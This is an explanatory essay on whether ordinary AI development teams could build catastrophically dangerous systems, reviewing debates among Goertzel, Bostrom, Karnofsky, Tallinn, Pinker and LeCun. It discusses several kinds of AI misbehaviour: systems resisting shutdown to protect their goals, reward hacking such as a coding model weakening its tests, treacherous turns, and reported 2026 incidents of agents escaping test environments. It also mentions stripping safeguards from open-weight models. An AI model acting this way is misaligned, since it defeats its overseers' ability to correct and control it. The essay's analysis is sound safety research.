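# Could ordinary AI development teams produce catastrophically dangerous systems?

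## The claim and what it compares

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who is most likely to build a system that causes a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Some think a competent team with ordinary commercial or scientific aims is unlikely to build one, and that the danger lies with people who intend harm or with a developer whose abilities far exceed everyone else's. Others think a team can follow the field's standard methods in good faith and still build a system it cannot control. The two views call for different precautions. Guarding powerful systems against theft and abuse would address most of the risk if malice is the main danger, but it would not stop a well-meaning team from losing control of a system built with standard methods.

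### Goertzel's statement of the claim

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has defended the more relaxed view of ordinary teams since at least 2010. He works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with general abilities at the human level or beyond. In his 2010 essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", he criticised a research organisation where he had been head of research for a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the institute in 2000, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel rejected its view that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AI will probably end humanity. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early systems.

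Goertzel (2015) gave the fuller version five years later in *Superintelligence*, a review of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. He broke the frightening argument into three claims: many possible minds would be far more powerful than humans and indifferent to them, the AIs that humans actually create will be like that, and such AIs will do things that are bad for people. He found the first claim hard to dispute and thought nobody could know whether the third was true. He objected to the second. He conceded that the AIs people build might turn out indifferent, but he argued that nobody had shown they probably will, since engineers who build and teach a mind are not drawing one at random.

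Goertzel observed that Bostrom never says outright that powerful AI developed through an "ordinary" process of science and engineering would probably kill everyone, but he thought Bostrom implied it through emphasis and phrasing. He read Bostrom's chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" as arguing only that nobody can rule doom out.

Goertzel's complaint about the burden of proof is fair, but it doesn't fully support his own view. Failing to show that the probability of catastrophe is high doesn't show that it is low. A one-in-a-hundred chance would fit the description "not probable" and would still be alarming. Goertzel partly admits this. He calls his optimism an intuition that he cannot prove, and he says that nobody knows enough to estimate even roughly how many plausible AIs would pursue human-like goals such as survival and power.

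Goertzel directly compares ordinary developers with malevolent ones only in a few sentences near the end of the review. He favours open-source development, in which anyone may read and reuse the code. He grants that a terrorist group or a dictator could copy such code and do terrible things with it. But he strongly suspects that they would move much more slowly than teams inside the modern technology community, so the wider community would reach AGI first.

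That is a claim about who finishes first. It implies less danger from malevolent builders because it expects mainstream teams to build the decisive system, but the safety of those teams is what is in dispute. The claim is in slight tension with the "nasty humans" of 2010, though the two are compatible, since a group too slow to build an advanced system may still be able to abuse someone else's.

On developers of exceptional ability, Goertzel was arguing against "vanguardism", his term for the idea that only a small, unusually rational group can be trusted to build a safe superintelligence. He found this idea openly in Yudkowsky's work and more faintly in Bostrom's. He summed up their fear as the accidental creation of hostile AI by "teams of ambitious but not-quite-smart-enough AI developers". This reverses Goertzel's own claim, since it treats the ordinary team as the hazard and the gifted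 few as the remedy. He thought a secretive elite was both dangerous and unrealistic, because Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were already driving progress. He also had a stake in the matter, as he was leading OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, at the time.

His position has changed little since. Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, from October 2025, responds to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He now saw fear itself as the main danger, because it could drive development underground to "the least scrupulous actors" or produce regulation that hands control to a small elite. He worries that this elite may be narrow and self-interested, or simply incompetent, not that it would have superior ability.

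A reader's comment under the essay quotes the book's thesis, which is more exact than its title. The thesis covers any group that builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current technologies". This condition concerns methods, so the thesis applies whatever the builder intends. Other developers share Goertzel's impatience with the case for doom. In *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world but offer no standard argument to answer. They chose the same book as the closest thing to one.

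### Three kinds of actor

An ordinary team is a mainstream developer that wants to build a useful product, uses the field's standard methods and intends no harm. Teams of any size count, including the largest AI companies. A malevolent actor is a person, group or state that builds, alters, steals or uses an AI system to cause serious harm. An exceptionally capable actor is a developer far more capable than the rest of the field, whatever its intentions.

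These labels overlap, because "malevolent" describes an aim and "exceptionally capable" describes a level of skill. A company that sells a chat assistant and leads its rivals by two years is both an ordinary team and an exceptionally capable actor. An ordinary team can also include someone malevolent. Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* that a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the right access could sabotage a system during its development.

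The overlap makes the claim hard to test. If the leading company caused a catastrophe by accident, defenders of the claim could say they had predicted it because the company was exceptionally capable, while opponents could say the same because it was an ordinary business using ordinary methods. The sensible way to settle this is to ask whether a mid-ranking team with the same methods would have reached the same result a year or two later. If so, the company's lead explains little beyond when the accident happened.

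### Four questions that the debate runs together

People who say that ordinary teams are "unlikely" to build a catastrophic system may be answering any of the following:

- Can a team that acts in good faith and uses standard methods produce such a system at all?
- How likely is one given team to do so in a given period? This is the risk per actor.
- How likely is it that at least one of all the ordinary teams does so in that period? This is the total risk.
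- How does the danger from ordinary teams compare with the danger from people who set out to cause harm?

The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests on whether AGI could be catastrophic at all. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) began from a list of shared beliefs drawn up by Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. One item was that AGI is "a potential existential risk", a threat to humanity's survival. Goertzel's first reply disputed Muehlhauser's views on rationality at length but did not dispute that item. In 2025 Goertzel still wrote that nobody can be certain that AGI will not lead to human extinction.

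"A competent team is unlikely to do this" is most naturally a statement about one team. But the total risk is what matters to everyone else, and a small chance per team can become a large one across many teams and years.

Comparing the danger from ordinary teams with the danger from deliberate harm only makes sense if both sides use the same unit. All the world's terrorists together are easily more dangerous than one careful laboratory, but a single terrorist may well be less dangerous than the whole industry. Even if malevolent actors are the greater danger, ordinary teams could still be a serious one, so Goertzel could be right to worry more about nasty humans and still be wrong to worry so little about ordinary teams.

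### How developers build and run current systems

The opposing view depends on what "standard methods" are. Most leading AI systems today are built around a large language model, which is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Developers set up a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the system's behaviour looks right, rather than writing that behaviour line by line.

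In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the network predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. The network gives every candidate token a probability. If it gave the correct token probability p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a very large number of these steps, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant.

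In post-training, the developer trains the network on examples of good answers, and then usually applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a human rater, another model or an automatic check scores the attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, describes two weaknesses in this procedure that don't depend on anyone's bad intentions. Once a model is more capable than the people who judge it, those people may be unable to tell a good output from a bad one. A model trained on accurate scores may also still behave badly in situations unlike those in its training.

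In the literature, "tool AI" means a model that only calculates and reports, leaving every action to a person. A developer turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and access to, for example, a web browser or a computer's command line. The model writes out an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. The loop can run for many steps without a person approving each one.

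Three terms recur throughout the debate:

**Reward hacking** is scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Reinforcement learning raises the score, but it gives developers more of what they want only where the two rise together. For example, a coding model rewarded when its program passes tests might learn to weaken the tests. Developers can make such tricks less likely by limiting how much the model explores during training, but Shah and colleagues note that this also produces fewer of the creative solutions developers want.

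**Misalignment** is a system's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Reward hacking can cause it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more narrowly, requiring that the system cause harm "knowingly", though they interpret that word broadly enough to include biases learned in training.

**Misuse** means that a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. For example, a hacker might use a model to help attack critical infrastructure. The model may be doing exactly what its user asked.

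An ordinary team can enable misuse without intending to. If it releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Someone may also steal parameters that the team keeps private. Shah and colleagues warn that in either case, whoever obtains the parameters can often remove the model's safeguards with a little further training.

### Three ways of sorting the causes

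Several researchers have classified the routes to disaster, each in a different way. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classifies dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and whether this happened before or after they were deployed. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider only systems that would transform the Earth and that humanity could neither stop nor survive. They classify the routes to such systems by what the developers knew and what they chose. Shah and colleagues group risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that determines which defences apply.

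| | Yampolskiy | Critch and Krueger | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Categories** | On purpose; by mistake; from the environment; independently (the system modifies itself). Each before or after deployment | Uncoordinated development; unrecognised power; unrecognised misalignment; involuntary deployment; voluntary deployment | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks (harm from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault) |
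| **Where good-faith failures mostly fall** | By mistake; independently | Uncoordinated development; unrecognised power; unrecognised misalignment; accidental release | Misalignment; mistakes; structural risks |
| **Where deliberate harm mostly falls** | On purpose | Voluntary deployment; theft, under involuntary deployment | Misuse |
| **Harm in view** | No fixed threshold | Human extinction | Significant harm to humanity, with no exact line |

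The same events would produce different counts of "accidents" and "attacks" under each scheme. Suppose a company trains a powerful system in good faith, and a terrorist group steals and deploys it. Yampolskiy classifies this as danger on purpose. Shah and colleagues treat theft by bad actors as part of the misuse problem. Critch and Krueger call it involuntary deployment, because they look at the event from the developers' side. Their category also includes careless leaks and systems that engineer their own release.

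Voluntary deployment is also a mixed category. Critch and Krueger include in it developers who are malicious, those who are merely indifferent to human survival, and those persuaded by a confusing moral argument. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, which leaves no obvious place for a developer who wants the harm. That gap is understandable in a company's plan for its own products, and they say their list is not exhaustive. But it makes their categories incomplete for comparing ordinary builders with malevolent ones.

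Uncoordinated development deserves more attention than it usually gets in this debate. Critch and Krueger imagine one group running a powerful system that lacks a key ability. A second group publishes an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system finds it and gains the ability. Neither group built the dangerous system, and each may have judged its own work correctly. An estimate of total risk that only combines each team's separate risk would miss this route.

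None of the three works gives a probability for ordinary failure or deliberate harm. Yampolskiy comes closest to ranking them when he calls AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because a hostile designer can include every other kind of flaw. That reason concerns how harmful such a system would be, not how often anyone would build one. Critch and Krueger explicitly decline to argue that an extinction-level disaster is likely. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and their plan addresses both of these, but they don't say which is more likely. Their employer is an ordinary team as defined above, and one of the most capable in the field.

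## Arguments from how AI systems are designed

Several people have argued that the way engineers design AI systems will make good-faith failures rare. They claim that a team following normal practice will build a safe system unless it makes a special effort to build an unsafe one. Their arguments differ in technical content, and some have held up better over time than others.

### Minds that people build and teach

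In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture in a class Goertzel was co-teaching at Rutgers University. According to Goertzel, who described the lecture in a public debate with Muehlhauser two years later, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its builders based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have practically no chance of being friendly to humans. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a system a friendly-looking goal and a roughly human-like design, raise it with care and bring it into society.

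Goertzel is right that imagining a mind drawn at random from all possible minds proves little. The proportion of those minds that are friendly matters only if the builder chooses blindly. Similarly, almost no arrangement of steel and rubber is a bicycle, but bicycle factories routinely make bicycles.

But there is a better argument for his opponents, and it doesn't need a blind choice. Bostrom developed it from earlier work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and it runs roughly as follows:

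1. Ability and aims can vary separately. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a system won't become benevolent merely by becoming clever.
2. Some intermediate steps help with a wide range of final goals. Acquiring resources is one, and so is staying switched on. Bostrom calls this idea the "instrumental convergence thesis".
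3. A system that is good at planning will find these steps by itself, whether or not anyone asked for them.
4. People need resources too, and they want to be able to switch machines off. A capable system whose goal leaves out something people value would therefore have reasons to work against them.

Suppose an AI system would achieve an expected amount V₁ of its goal if it keeps running and V₀ if someone switches it off. Preventing the shutdown then gains V₁ − V₀, so a system that pursues only its goal will prevent it whenever doing so sacrifices less of the goal than that. The difference is positive whether the goal is to cure cancer or to calculate the digits of pi. It disappears only if the goal itself gives enough weight to stopping when people ask, which someone would have to build in.

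In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel accepts much of this as an account of what could happen, but he objects to the words "in principle". He points out that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He offers an "Interdependency Thesis" in place of the first of Bostrom's two theses, suggesting that in the actual world each level of intelligence will tend to come with some goals much more often than with others. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence caring only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel objects that Bostrom gave no evidence for this, and he expects that such a system would soon lose that goal once it had to deal with the real world.

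He objected to a different step in the argument for instrumental convergence. He agreed that certain sub-goals would help a wide range of agents, but denied that many real agents would therefore pursue them. He thought this inference assumes a process like natural selection, in which the survivors are the agents that acquired resources and protected themselves. Careful engineering might not produce such agents.

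Muehlhauser answered that planning is what makes a system intelligent. A good planner can work out from its goal that resources are useful, without having evolved to value them. If its designers add rules against acquiring resources, it has a reason to look for ways around the rules. Muehlhauser also couldn't see why a system would judge its final goal to be stupid and replace it with another. Goertzel had sketched a reason in the first part of the dialogue. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind will run partly on implicit processes, and these may move it away from absurd goals over time. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

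If experience can make a system drift away from a goal that its engineers find absurd, it can also make the system drift away from the goal they gave it on purpose. In his 2015 review, Goertzel set out six tenets that he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and said which ones he accepted. He tended to agree that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals will probably stop pursuing those goals if it can modify itself freely. He also partly agreed that its later goals would have little in common with human values. He disagreed only with the last step, that this would quite likely end the human race.

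These are large concessions. Goertzel is right that the descendants of an engineered mind are not random either, but a process that is far from random can still produce results its designers would hate. By his own account, building and teaching a mind determine mainly its starting point. His optimism about where it ends up therefore needs another basis, which in the review is largely a hunch that very advanced minds will outgrow goals and resource-gathering altogether.

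Bostrom discusses an AI that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel thought such cases refuted simplistic designs built around an explicit reward or utility function, but didn't apply to machine intelligence in general. He was defending a system that would absorb complex human values by interacting with people.

Today's language models combine both sides of that contrast. Pretraining on an enormous quantity of human writing is a fair approximation of absorbing human values without anyone writing them down, and Goertzel deserves some credit here. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, the approach he thought the smile example counted against. The match isn't exact, because the reward changes a model's parameters during training and the finished model need not contain any representation of the reward. But mainstream teams do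 use reinforcement learning, so a defence that exempts only other designs doesn't cover their systems.

Reinforcement learning also weakens his objection about natural selection, because it is a kind of selection process, though it selects for high scores rather than survival. If keeping access or avoiding interruption raised a model's score during training, the algorithm would strengthen those behaviors even if no engineer wanted them. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments on trained models.

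In a 2010 essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published, Goertzel proposed building early artificial general intelligences (AGIs), such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study their ethics and thinking and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought there would be time for this because he expected AI to improve gradually, at least until it reached the level of a highly intelligent human.

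This programme is sensible but has a gap. One of Bostrom's worries is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel suggested studying this with AIs below the human level. But both men would expect a weak system to behave well, so seeing it do so wouldn't show which of them is right, though bad behaviour would be much more informative. The programme also requires developers who will stop if the results are bad, which depends more on their incentives than on the system's design.

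Neither side had a rigorous argument at the time. Muehlhauser conceded in 2012 that nobody had published a clear, formal case for near-certain doom that satisfied him. Goertzel ended their dialogue by saying that reason was "far weaker than intuition" for both of them.

### Advanced AI as a version of Google Maps

Goertzel was talking about minds with goals of their own, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that advanced AI would need such goals. In May and June 2011, while trying to judge the value of the Singularity Institute's work, he discussed it by phone and then by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype and who thought the work important (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the phone call. He suspected that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI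 might not apply to whatever people ended up building.

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A user enters a destination, and the software returns a route and a picture of it. The user can insist on a particular road and get a new route. The software never drives the car. Karnofsky saw no reason why a vastly more capable system couldn't work in the same way for any goal at all, and on 18 May he sent Tallinn a sketch of the program. In words, it does the following:

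1. It works out what the user wants and turns this into a scoring rule for outcomes.
2. It takes the first action on a fixed list of possible actions and predicts, from a fixed body of data, what would happen if someone performed it.
3. It scores the predicted outcome. If the score beats the best so far, it remembers this action as the new leader.
4. It repeats the prediction and the scoring for every other action on the list.
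5. It reports the leading action to the user, with a display that breaks the plan into parts and shows the likely consequences of each.

The program looks for the action *a* that maximizes U(P(*a*, D)), where D is the data, P is the prediction function and U is the scoring rule. Karnofsky thought only P would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. The program contains no code to collect new data, rewrite itself or act on the world.

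He expected this design to come first because he thought nearly all existing software worked this way. Such software is useful and easy to control, and people connect it to machinery only when they are very confident that it is safe. He wrote that wiring Google Maps to the steering wheel was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Karnofsky called his tool enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried that someone would use it to take over the world. He thought it would be safe in the hands of a well-meaning person who accepted checks from other people. His argument therefore attributes the danger to the user rather than the builder, much as Goertzel's remark about nasty humans does. Tallinn agreed that the tool would be unsafe, but because of bugs and badly worded questions as well as malice.

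Tallinn's most important reply was that someone could write a trivial "master" program that put a question to the predictor, carried out the answer and then asked again. He imagined one that kept asking which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky's program already searches for the action that best achieves a goal, so changing "report" to "do" in its last line and repeating the process is enough to make an agent. Karnofsky granted that the step was probably trivial, but he was less sure that a program able only to send data could achieve as much as a well-funded person with a body.

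Tallinn argued that a sensible team might write the loop because rival groups would each want the most powerful system, and one way to get more out of a system would be to cut the time it spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch a system on would probably win whether or not the system modified itself.

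Tallinn also predicted that developers would use early versions of an AGI to help build later ones, as programmers already use compilers to compile themselves. He pointed out that software teams are always looking for programming talent, and an early AGI would be an obvious source of it. Karnofsky had doubts about this. Evolution had shaped human prediction by trial and error over millions of years, so even a very clever machine might struggle to improve on it quickly. An owner would also have more tempting things to ask for, such as cures or superweapons. Where teams did use the system to improve itself, he bet that they would do it in clearly safe ways, such as asking it for suggestions and considering them, rather than giving it an open-ended task with full authority to act.

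Tallinn and Karnofsky also argued about whether prediction could be dangerous. Tallinn asked what would stop a system from seizing more computing power when given a very hard question. He later added that because they had defined the whole system as an AGI, its prediction function hid every difficult problem. Karnofsky replied that prediction is a calculation, and that people can think about an action without performing it. Tallinn also thought Karnofsky's forecast was unlikely because it required too many conditions to hold at once.

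Practice in 2026 supports Tallinn's view of the loop. AI companies sell agents, and the loop that runs them is close to his master program. Agents appeal to customers in large part because they don't have to approve every step, which removes the delay that Tallinn expected competitors to eliminate. Reasonable people were tempted to connect systems that recommend actions to systems that carry them out, and they needed no malice to do it.

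Tallinn's prediction about programming has also held up, since companies now report what share of their AI research AI leads. Karnofsky's forecast isn't entirely wrong, though, because a company can say that AI "leads" a piece of work while its staff still examine every proposed change, which is the arrangement he described. If the staff approve changes they no longer have time to understand, the arrangement is closer to what Tallinn feared. AI's reported share of the work doesn't show which of these is happening unless the company also explains how the work is checked.

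Karnofsky was right about prediction in one respect, because a language model takes in text, calculates probabilities for the next token and stops. It doesn't search for more computers during the calculation, and it acts only when someone connects it to other software. But a tool can do harm through its answers alone if people follow plans they can't check, and Tallinn mentioned manipulative answers as a possible side effect.

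Karnofsky was further off about where the prediction function would come from. Developers got broad abilities by training networks on human text, without anyone writing down how those abilities work. He had thought people would have to understand general intelligence, write down the procedure and run it on better hardware. Learning by trial and error seemed hopeless to him because it would need a perfect simulation of the whole world. He was confident that the function would be a straightforward calculation partly because he assumed people would know what they had put into it.

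So the exchange supports the claim that a safer design exists and a team could choose it, but it does little to support the claim that ordinary engineering is safe by default. A developer that sold only advice would remove many of the ways a system can do damage by itself. But it would have to turn away customers who want the work done for them, and it couldn't stop a buyer from writing a program that acts on the advice automatically.

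### A claimed proof that most machine learning is safe

Karnofsky's argument was informal, whereas Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) tried to settle part of the question with mathematics in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and many of the paper's examples involve cars.

They argue that the usual definition of the alignment problem is too broad because it counts any bad outcome the designers didn't want as misalignment. If a company trained self-driving cars that worked perfectly, and professional drivers then lost their jobs and rioted, the cars would be misaligned under this definition. The combustion engine would be misaligned too. They argue that a definition that applies to all technology doesn't help people decide what to worry about in AI.

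To remedy this, they separate two kinds of misalignment. In the "strategic" kind, the learner changes the world as part of maximising its reward. In the "agnostic" kind, the learner does not change the world while it learns, and the harm comes later as a side effect.

They illustrate the strategic kind with a fleet of cars that keeps learning while driving on real roads. The designers reward the cars for avoiding accidents, driving close to the legal speed and giving a smooth ride, but forget to reward them for carrying people. One day all the cars stop and the passengers get out to see why. The cars then lock their doors and drive away empty at exactly the speed limit, which earns them a very high reward.

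The formal version needs four definitions:

- An *alignment verifier* is a function that looks at a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to humans and 0 if it isn't.
- A probability distribution over such sequences is *δ-aligned* if a sequence drawn from it is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, at most one sequence in a thousand is bad.
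- A *buffered environment* is a simulator, which the learner experiences in place of the real world.
- A learner is *δ-non-strategic* if it learns in a buffered environment and the behaviour it arrives at is δ-aligned inside that environment.

Their main theorem is that learning from data is non-strategic. Learning from data means using any method that fits a function to a fixed set of examples, which includes most image recognition and translation, as well as training a network to predict missing words. The proof treats the set of examples as the simulator. Each example is a pair (*x*, *y*), such as a photograph and its correct label. The simulator picks a pair at random and gives the learner *x*, and the learner guesses *y*. The guess doesn't affect which pair comes next. The verifier checks only the pairs, so its verdict doesn't depend on what the learner does, and examples that were acceptable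 at the start remain acceptable.

The proof is correct, but it establishes much less than the word "safe" suggests, because the verifier can't see the learner's output. A medical model that read patients' records and recommended poison would do badly on its training measure, but the theorem would still classify it as non-strategic because it wouldn't change the records. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have shown only that a system can't manipulate the world during training if nothing it does during training affects the world. They acknowledge that a non-strategic learner may still cause a catastrophe after release, and they attribute such a catastrophe to side effects or malicious use, which they don't regard as problems specific to AI. Classifying a system as non-strategic therefore offers little reassurance that an ordinary team couldn't cause a disaster.

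A separate theorem covers reinforcement learning in a simulator. Here the learner's actions do affect what happens next, so a person has to check the result by inspecting *m* simulated runs chosen at random. If *m* is at least ln(1/ν)/δ and the person finds every run acceptable, the behaviour is δ-aligned with confidence 1 − ν. This holds because, if the true rate of bad runs were some δ′ greater than δ, the chance of seeing none in *m* runs would be (1 − δ′)^*m*, which is less than e^(−δ*m*) and so less than ν.

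To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in a thousand is bad, a person would have to inspect about 3,000 runs and find nothing wrong. For fewer than one in a million, they would have to inspect about 3 million. Inspecting 3,000 runs is manageable for a narrow product. It is much less reassuring for a system that millions of people use every day, because a failure rate of one in a thousand means a thousand failures in every million uses. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the inspectors would have to show that the failure rate is extremely low, which would take an enormous number of runs.

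The theorem also depends on the Human Validator Assumption, that a person who watches a run can tell whether it is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't think this is true in general. In their counterexample, a company trains a chatbot on web text and then uses reinforcement learning to train it further to make people happy. The system learns that less intelligent people tend to be happier, and it steers its conversations to make people less intelligent. If the simulator doesn't explicitly track intelligence, an inspector sees cheerful people and approves. The researchers call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and leave it to future research.

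Language models trained as agents match these conditions only in part. Pretraining counts as learning from data, so the main theorem covers it. The same proof would also cover the simplest kind of post-training, in which the model gives one answer to each prompt from a fixed list and receives a score. The answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so the learner counts as non-strategic even if it earns its scores by flattering the raters. The theorem no longer applies when training tasks have many steps, because the agent's behaviour then changes the states it meets. For example, an agent that edits a file will see the edited file at the next step.

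The developer then has to rely on the theorem about simulators. A sealed test computer could reasonably count as a simulator. The Human Validator Assumption is harder to satisfy, since a person would have to read a long record of the agent's work and judge all of it correctly. Shah and colleagues expect this to become increasingly difficult as models become more capable than their human judges. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the agent's behaviour inside the simulator, and customers will use the agent outside it. Neither theorem applies if the sealed computer leaks, or if the developer deliberately lets the agent learn on the open internet or from live customers.

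Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who claimed the proof, think an ordinary team could go badly wrong with systems that learn by acting in the world. They call reinforcement learning in the real world "not safe categorically" and want more alignment research before anyone permits it. They also stress that the danger requires no scientific breakthrough. Using the data, computers and algorithms available in 2020, a company could build a decent product from data, release it to the public and let it go on learning from experience. The companies in their examples intend no harm and are not far ahead of their rivals.

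## Arguments from developers' competence and self-interest

A popular reason for trusting ordinary teams is that, even if a design can go wrong, the people who build it might notice and fix the problem before it does serious damage. It doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI. Proponents argue that anyone clever enough to build a very powerful system would be clever enough to test it first. Developers also have an interest in avoiding disaster, since companies want to keep their customers and employees want to stay alive.

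### Pinker, LeCun and Brooks

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker rejects scenarios in which an AI pursues a goal to ruinous lengths, such as flooding a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or turning everyone into paper clips because it was told to make paper clips. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, he calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises he considers absurd. The first is that humans could design an all-powerful AI yet be "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. The second is that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet misunderstand a simple request. He had made the argument in nearly the same words in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and in *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular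 Science article adapted from it.

The premise about the AI's blunders conflicts with Pinker's claim earlier in the same chapter that being smart "is not the same as wanting something", so a superintelligent robot need not want power. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But if intelligence and goals are separate, a system could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else. Pinker insists that weighing conflicting goals and reading a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence, not extra features that engineers might forget to add. That may be true of the ability to work out what people want, but having that ability doesn't give the system a reason to do what they want. His case therefore depends mainly on the people who build the system.

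He describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. As evidence, he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and he credits governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics. In another version, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that pursues one goal and ignores all others "artificially stupid", and doubts that a sophisticated society would build one and give it power. He also advises against building a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer.

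Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which he wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. In June 2023 he said, "if you realize it’s not safe, you just don’t build it" (Fortune, 2023). His favourite comparison is with jet engines. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, since none existed, but engineers eventually made them extremely reliable. He told TIME that it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet and send a thousand people across the ocean in it without testing it first.

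LeCun has kept to this view through the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and, in one case, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he has "zero concerns" about them and calls them "totally preventable" failures of oversight and design. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if developers adopt proper safety standards, and that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report).

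LeCun also makes a separate argument that large language models are too limited ever to reach human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports from a lecture in Paris. If he is right, today's developers are harmless because their methods are weak, however careful or careless they are. This argument is a forecast about technology, and LeCun has a stake in it because he promotes a rival design.

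The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, relies less on testing and more on expertise. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told worried readers to "relax. Chill", saying they had misunderstood the progress in AI and how far away a machine with its own intentions was. The Robot Report quotes him calling AI systems "very narrow tools". In an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he observed that people who call AI an existential threat, such as Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, don't work in AI. More recently he has concentrated on hype, and Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* reports that he considers language models masterful bullshitters. That criticism is about their reliability and leaves open how dangerous a better system would be.

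### The premises of the argument

Taken together, these versions need something like the following:

1. The builders of a powerful system understand how it could be dangerous.
2. Their tests reveal the danger before they give the system much power.
3. They can afford to wait while they fix it.
4. If a failure gets through anyway, people can correct it.

Developers will prevent failures only if the first three premises all hold. A critic who refutes just one of them has shown that there will be accidents, which LeCun and Pinker already accept. To show that an accident could lead to catastrophe, the critic also has to refute the fourth premise, which concerns the failures that developers don't prevent.

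### What builders understand

Nobody has a theory of language models comparable to the well-tested theory engineers use to calculate the loads on a bridge. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that nuclear reactors still have accidents even though their physics is well understood, whereas even the people who create AI do not understand its inner workings. They add that large models have shown abilities nobody had predicted, such as reasoning in several steps.

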